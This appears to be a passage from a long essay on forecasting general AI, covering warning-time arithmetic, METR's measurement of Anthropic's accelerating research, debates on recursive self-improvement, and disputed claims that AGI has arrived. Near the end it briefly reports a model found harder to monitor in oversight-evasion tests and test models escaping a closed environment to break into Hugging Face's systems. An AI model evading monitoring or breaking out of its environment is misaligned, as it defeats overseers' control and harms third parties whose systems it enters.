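| 6 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 2% | 13% |
| 18 | 1% | 37% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 30 | 0.25% | 78% |

Someone who records only whether the system usually finishes will see four failures and then a success, even though the developers made the same proportional improvement each time. METR's time horizon avoids much of this problem because it combines results from tasks of many lengths. At an error rate of 2%, the system in the example would finish 34-step projects half the time, and at 1% it would finish 69-step projects half the time. The system's horizon therefore doubles every six months without a sudden jump.

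Percentages can mislead even people who record every score, as they misled Todd in his early forecasts. A score that starts at 1.25% and doubles every six months reaches 5% after one year, 20% after two and 80% after three. On an ordinary chart the third year looks like a breakthrough, but on a logarithmic scale the line is straight. The doubling has to stop before 100%, so odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are a better scale near the top. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds by 2.25, the same as going from 10% to 20%.

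In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. An arithmetic answer had counted only if every digit was right. When they instead counted how many characters separated each answer from the correct one, models in the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, exact matching and multiple choice.

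Wei answered that exact matching is often the right way to score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported jumps that smoother scoring did not remove. On several tests, even with a score that gave partial credit, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

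So scoring explained many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Wei's reply also matters for predicting how sudden the effects of AI will be. An employer who can use only finished projects would find a system that completes 1.7% of them nearly useless and one that completes 61% very useful. The employer could have foreseen this change more than a year ahead by tracking the error rate, but the system would still have become useful quite quickly.

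In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to get such a warning. They gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in models without that training. In some cases they could predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Epoch AI estimated that year that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, so this was a little less than a year's notice.

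### How many months of notice

The notice people get from a milestone depends on how far ahead of general AI it comes, how often anyone tests for it and how quickly they publish the result. Suppose AI systems reach the milestone *L* months before general AI arrives. Evaluators test for it every *I* months and report a success *d* months after the test. AI could reach the milestone at any point between two tests, so on average half an interval passes before the next one:

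average notice = *L* − *I*/2 − *d*

In the worst case, AI reaches the milestone just after a test, and the notice is the lead minus the test interval and the reporting delay (*L* − *I* − *d*). With a lead of 18 months, a test every six months and a two-month reporting delay, the average notice is 13 months and the worst is 10. If AI progress then doubles in speed, the lead shrinks to nine months, but the test interval and reporting delay stay the same. The average notice falls to four months and the worst to one.

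| Speed of progress | Lead | Average notice | Worst case | Average with monthly tests, reported in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 18 months | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| 1.4 times | 12.9 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| 2 times | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 times | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |

A negative number means that general AI arrives before anyone reports the milestone. Evaluators can recover much of the lost notice by testing more often. They could also choose an earlier milestone, but earlier milestones usually have a weaker link to general AI and produce more false alarms.

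The formula also assumes that *L* is known, but nobody knows how long before general AI any milestone will come. If the lead is equally likely to be 6 or 30 months, the average notice is still 13 months, but there is a 50% chance of getting only one month. People who had planned for 13 months would then be badly unprepared.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the intervals between milestones are shrinking is METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free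 for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

For its main public measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

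When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the example above, the average warning is about eight months if progress is 1.4 times as fast and about four months if it is twice as fast.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% guess is harder to check because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from the published report. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through the study, the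 company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions, which is a reason for outsiders to want more than one evaluator.

The benchmark result also concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to other work. Progress on those tasks could double in speed while the abilities that limit progress toward general AI improve at the old rate. Benchmark milestones would then arrive closer together, but general AI might not arrive any sooner.

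People who saw only public models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from those models alone, one could argue that progress took a single step up with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores for unreleased models rule that out. A company's delay before releasing a model is therefore part of *d*, and people who test only public models have less notice than they think.

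Measurement doesn't entirely prevent surprise, even among specialists. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because people inside AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. These statements gave some warning, but the companies also have commercial reasons to make them, and it took an outside measurement to persuade many people.

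### Whether faster research feeds on itself

A one-time doubling in the speed of progress would shorten everyone's notice once. A much more sudden arrival would require progress to keep accelerating, with better AI producing still faster research. If progress starts at its old speed when AI reaches the milestone but then doubles in speed every nine months, an 18-month lead shrinks to about 11 months. Average notice falls to about six months, instead of the 13 that someone would expect if they estimated the lead from earlier intervals.

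Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it is reasonable to expect this kind of compounding by default. She was not part of METR's Anthropic project and did not see the unredacted report. She argues that AI must already be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their work is only one input to progress. Suppose better software and more training compute each contributed half of the previous growth. If compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to triple for total growth to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If experiments and labor are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

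Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra thinks the required speed-up is now perhaps tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, but that agreement is not strong support. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

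In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic increased both by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the speed-up in software progress. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

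If AI labor caused nearly all of the acceleration, research could keep speeding up with the chips a company already has. If much of it came from extra experiments, further acceleration depends on buying more chips, which takes time and money and is easier for outsiders to notice.

The researcher Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could improve itself very far on a fixed supply of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that this self-improvement will run for many orders of magnitude within three years and produce about ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

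In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) moved toward Kokotajlo's view during the autumn. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and finds next year plausible, mainly because progress in mathematics has been unexpectedly fast. AI systems there solve well-defined problems through persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems. Mathematicians want to understand why a result holds, but an AI company can use a training method that works without knowing why.

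One objection to recursive self-improvement is that someone must first turn a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a measure that AI can't game, which is most of the work. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Past advances also spread well beyond the tasks their inventors had in mind. For example, researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

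Patel's reply supports the claim that AI could improve quickly on measures like these, but it doesn't show how long the improvements would continue, so Erdil can accept METR's findings and still expect the feedback loop to stop. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

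The disagreement produces testable forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least two and a half times the probability that Erdil did. An earlier and more useful milestone would be a measured change in the speed of research at a company whose supply of chips for experiments had stayed the same, but only the companies have the data to measure this.

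### Acting on a milestone

Milestones could lower the chance of a real jump if governments or companies agreed in advance to slow development when AI reached one. They could also help people prepare for a jump without making it less likely. Sarma and colleagues propose "reassessment triggers" mainly for preparation. Under their proposal, planners should revise any assumption that general AI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

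The second trigger may be close. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those figures reaches 50% in early 2027. But "leading" work may not be the same as "substantially automating" it, and planners would have to settle that before they could say whether the trigger had been met.

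Sarma and colleagues advise against treating triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests that researchers designed to last, and no single one of these milestones led to a dramatic change of policy. They think people will dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. Without an automatic response, their triggers are more flexible but also easier to ignore, because a government that has promised only to reassess can do so without changing its policy.

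They also match responses to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for displaced workers can follow changes in the labor market, but governments have to build the programs in advance, and legislating and setting them up takes years. Even the original 13 months in the warning-time example would be too short. A trigger is useful only for responses that can be completed within the notice it gives, such as tightening a company's security or delaying a release, so slower preparations have to begin before the milestone.

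Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger that is already in use. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in a private version was just below 2. Brinsa also reports that the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

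The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but under a pass/fail threshold it counted as "not yet". Publishing the estimate and its range would have given outsiders more warning than the pass/fail result did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later, on November 10, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

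There is some evidence that thresholds lead companies to prepare. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened the security and safeguards around Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. Evidence that a milestone has slowed AI development is much harder to find, and Anthropic continued to develop new models after strengthening its safeguards.

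Public targets might even speed up development. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip became a shared plan for the semiconductor industry, and Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies invested to keep up with the predicted pace because they feared falling behind. AI developers likewise train for prominent benchmarks, and several of the measures that Patel suggests for guiding AI research would also make good forecasting milestones. But nobody has shown that naming a milestone for general AI made it arrive sooner, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to pursue most of these abilities anyway.

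Detailed reporting involves a similar risk. The internal figures that would give outsiders the earliest warning of a feedback loop may also help a rival company start one. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record the automation of their research in standard formats, so that they could later share the figures securely with regulators and trusted evaluators. This could warn governments without revealing the methods to rivals, but everyone else would still have to rely on the judgment of the few people allowed to see the figures.

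## Whether general AI could arrive without agreement that it has

Most people will never see a company's internal figures, so they have to judge from public signs whether general AI is close or already here. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued that no public sign would settle the question, and that people could go on disputing the accumulating evidence until general AI arrived. His argument is easier to test now that the president of OpenAI says general AI is here and several prominent researchers say it isn't.

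### Evidence and permission to act

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups made up of three real students, nobody reported the smoke.

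If students in groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in three of eight groups, or 38%.

Yudkowsky thinks the students held back because they didn't want to look panicky. Each hid their worry, saw two people who seemed calm, and carried on. He argues that a fire alarm works by removing this embarrassment. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

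A milestone could therefore be useful as evidence that general AI is near, which is how forecasters use it, or as a way to give people shared permission to act. Yudkowsky expected milestones to provide some evidence but never that permission.

In interviews afterward, the students who hadn't reported the smoke gave a different explanation. They said they had decided it was harmless, perhaps steam or vapor from the air conditioning. They may have been saving face. But if they were telling the truth, the other students' calm had misled them about the danger, and clearer evidence would have helped. Clearer milestones would likewise help AI researchers who think AGI is far away mainly because their colleagues seem unworried.

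### Why he thought no milestone would work

Yudkowsky expected AI to succeed first at tasks that were easier than people had thought, and skeptics could then fairly point this out, as they did with chess. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in March 2016, because its methods were more general. He said nobody knew whether it was a sign that AGI would arrive within ten years. Those ten years ended six months before OpenAI's announcement, and people still disagree about whether it was.

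He also thought the signs that leading scientists said they were waiting for would come too late. The scientists would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with existing tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them as intelligent in conversation. He expected the last sign only once AGI existed.

Yudkowsky's historical cases concern experts who misjudged how close they were to an invention. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concluded that an expert who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether success is two years away or fifty.

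These cases show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before an invention, but they don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for their errors. By contrast, the earliest forecasters of human-level AI mostly expected it too soon. Fermi also gave a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, so this one miss doesn't show that he was badly calibrated.

Others questioned the comparison with fire alarms. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often ignore real alarms, and that groups have other ways to overcome their hesitation. One early reader of the essay pointed out that people obey alarms partly because schools drill them to do so. Even a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone might work as an alarm if governments and companies had practiced their response.

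An alarm may not have to be undeniable, either. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model of how people join a crowd, which also applies to speaking out. Suppose 100 researchers privately believe that general AI is close, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs no colleagues to have spoken, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 will speak. But if the second researcher needs two colleagues instead of one, only the first will speak. A milestone that emboldens one more person could therefore change the whole public debate or have no effect, and a survey of private beliefs wouldn't reveal which, because those beliefs are the same in both cases.

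### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to choose warning signs. Experts list the abilities that AI still lacks and draw an arrow from each one to the abilities that depend on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, or warning sign, because acquiring it would make a lot of other progress possible. One candidate in the paper's example for high-level machine intelligence was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognize when it is relevant and reuse it.

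If experts and officials choose canaries together, each knows that the others have accepted the signs in advance. That could supply some of the permission that Yudkowsky thought would be missing. They still have to recognize the ability when it appears, which is difficult if developers find a substitute for it. For example, an AI system that writes notes to itself and searches them later can do some of what flexible memory does, so experts might disagree about whether AI has acquired the ability.

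### Reactions to milestones since 2017

Shortly before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two answered. One of their examples was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the test of understanding pronouns, on which the best systems then scored 50% to 60%. No system reached that score within the two years, but language models reached about 90% later in 2019. Few people outside the field noticed, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction that milestones would pass without an alarm.

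ChatGPT fits it less well. After its release in November 2022, it became much easier to say in public that advanced AI might be close and dangerous. Thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful systems for six months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. AI researchers also moved their median date for HLMI 13 years earlier.

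It had become acceptable to talk, but people had no agreed plan, and the companies did not pause. ChatGPT also wasn't a milestone that anyone had defined. Using it changed people's minds, but a forecaster who watched only test scores might have seen nothing special that November, because OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months.

Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end. If AGI arrives in the next few years, he could count 2023 as part of that final period. This makes his claim hard to refute, because nobody can tell whether an alarm came early enough until people agree on when AGI arrived.

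### Claims that AGI is already here

When Dean Ball called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, Cotra objected that it still failed at some useful work. In Planned Obsolescence, she attributed such failures partly to missing abilities and doubted that better prompts or tools would fix them. She wrote that AI agents surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks but lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Flexible long-term memory is almost exactly the canary that Cremer and Whittlestone had suggested five years earlier.

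OpenAI's leaders made stronger claims in 2026. Sam Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Heath (2026) reported in TIME on August 26, in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, that Altman forecast OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The forecast has a deadline, but only Altman would decide whether it had been met, and outsiders may never see the system. Brockman told TIME that people might recognize AGI's arrival only in retrospect.

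Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company considers the model the likely onset of AGI, and presents this view alongside the charter's definition. Brockman was vaguer, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

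Under the version of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel's decision would have been a real example of jury resolution, with a great deal of money at stake. Once the contract's AGI trigger was gone, OpenAI's president could announce the AGI era without any panel's agreement.

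Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term and doubts that people will ever identify a single moment when everything changed. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman was making a historical claim, not reporting that Astra had passed a test. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of later phones, and Astra might begin an era in the same way. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence does not show that it is better than people at most economically valuable work.

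If only historians can judge whether general AI has arrived, no one can check the claim when checking would be most useful. A government can't wait for their verdict before deciding how to regulate the system.

Other executives used the term "AGI" differently. In late August, 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) quoted Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", a qualification that fits poorly with the word "general". Huang added that the industry had not even agreed on what intelligence is. On September 6, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI. Either the estimate predated Astra, or the company's leaders were applying different standards.

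Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI was two to three years away, so by his standard it had not arrived. His estimate had long been five to ten years, and early in 2026 it was three to five, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. In his latest statement, reported on December 2 in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but did not say whether AGI had arrived. His deadline for an internal AGI is still a few weeks away.

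### Levels of AGI and a ten-part score

Some of this disagreement comes from combining two questions: how general a system is and how good it is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates them in Musser's article. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely write. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, applies a higher standard of ability. He finds that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

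*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns the same distinction into a grid. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level depends on how well it does most of them:

- Emerging: as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as well as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at the 90th percentile of skilled adults or above.
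- Virtuoso: at the 99th percentile or above.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and judged that no general system was yet Competent. Using these levels, Agüera y Arcas can be right that AGI arrived in 2023, and Goertzel can also be right that AI is still a long way from the higher levels.

"Levels of AGI" does not supply a list of tasks, so a system's level can depend on who writes the list. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 tasks, which makes it Competent. If an evaluator adds 30 tasks that take weeks of learning on the job, and the system fails them all, it succeeds on only 46% and is no longer Competent, even though the system has not changed.

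*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
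| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total for GPT-5 dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. The scoring also doesn't count progress above the human standard. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so solving a Millennium Prize problem would not have raised its score. A model with full marks in everything except storing long-term memories would score 90%, though it might learn nothing lasting from a year in a job.

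Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that developers can hide such gaps with workarounds, or "capability contortions". For example, a model with a very large working memory can hold a whole project there, which looks like long-term memory until the project becomes too big.

### Different verdicts on one system

The overall score also depends on how the ten ability scores are combined. Adding them lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while taking their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) does not. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for storing memories. If it gained one point there, its total would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49%.

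Either method could be right, depending on the use. An employer who can give a person the parts of a job that AI does poorly may care about the total. Someone who wants to know whether AI can run a company alone should care more about the weakest ability. The next table shows how much verdicts on today's AI differ.

| Standard | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Does things nobody directly trained it for | Met in 2023, in their view |
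| Emerging AGI | Matches an unskilled person on most non-physical tasks | Met by 2023 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Passes four tests, including a video game | Unresolved in mid-2026 |
| Hassabis | Covers the full range of human thinking and has original ideas | Not met, in his view |
| HLMI | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met |

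Two people who follow the technology closely could still date the arrival of AGI years apart. One might use the term as soon as a system is broadly capable, despite glaring weaknesses, while the other might wait until the system no longer falls short of people in any area, by which time it will be far beyond them in most others.

Precise milestones can give people a question they can answer, but they can't settle who is using the term "general AI" correctly. One example is Hassabis's "Einstein test". Developers would train an AI only on scientific knowledge from before 1901, then see whether it could work out the results Albert Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity, without any hints. Judges would know what a successful answer looked like. But the developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and even the choice of question could be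 a hint. Almost no human physicist would have passed, so failure would not show that an AI was less capable than people. Passing would be better evidence of original thinking than of general AI.

Written criteria should quickly settle disputes over a proof or a finished video game, but disputes could also last longer over milestones that depend on how much human help remains. Cotra, for example, expects an ambiguous period before AI becomes self-sufficient.

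### When the developer underestimates its own system

A company could also build a system without realizing what it can do. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of François Chollet's puzzle tests, puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game with no stated rules or goal. According to 新智元, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on its own. Nvidia then added software that preserved the model's memory when its context filled up, and a supervisor that redirected it when it repeated itself without making progress. The score rose to 100% without any change to the model.

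Chollet objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those does not count as one on the benchmark. Engineers can adapt their software to games they have already seen, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Still, if other software can more than triple a model's score, the developer's own tests may miss much of what the model can do.

An AI system might also conceal what it can do. Axios reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

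Milestones are most useful against this kind of surprise, because the developer has full access to the system and a strong interest in knowing whether it meets them. But the developer has to test the model with the best available tools and retest it as those tools improve. Otherwise a failed test shows only that the model couldn't pass with that setup.

### When only the developer knows

In December 1942, Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The milestone was about as precise as a milestone can be, and the scientists in the room agreed they had reached it. Most of the world learned of atomic weapons 32 months later, from the news about Hiroshima. Good resolution criteria settled the question only for people with access to the experiment.

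AI companies also have systems that the public can't examine. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for extra safety testing, so the model existed for some time before customers could use it. In July, according to Axios, the company disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The summary of an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), refers to internal OpenAI experiments on proving problems such as Navier–Stokes. The public learned about this work because the company chose to describe it or because something had gone wrong.

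No government is certain to find out earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American pre-release review is voluntary and does not amount to approval, and that Europe has no pre-release check. Even a compulsory check at release could come too late for a system that a company used only for its own research. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders who rely on indirect signals to be far worse than the laboratories at judging how much AI research is automated. A milestone can prevent a hidden arrival only if outsiders have a right to test for it or the company must report reaching it.

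Anthropic's November announcement about its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a partial exception, because the company reported a milestone in its internal research. Anthropic made the announcement in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing and based it on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

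Acting on expectations can avoid a delay caused by measurement. Suppose progress is 1.5 times as fast as the old rate in January and rises steadily to twice the old rate in July. A company that averages over the previous six months will measure 1.75 in July. If the trend continues, its measured figure won't reach 2 until October, when the true rate is already 2.25. A company that acts on what it expects can begin its precautions in July or earlier.

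However, an expectation is harder to check. A company could forecast slow progress to postpone its own safety obligations, or fast progress to impress investors. METR's redacted assessment, published five days before Anthropic's statement, gives the statement some outside support. But two well-informed people could read the same internal data and disagree about whether Anthropic met the threshold in August, met it in November or has not yet met it. The company could make such a threshold easier to score by publishing the probability it gives to each rate of progress over the next six months and later reporting the rate it measured.
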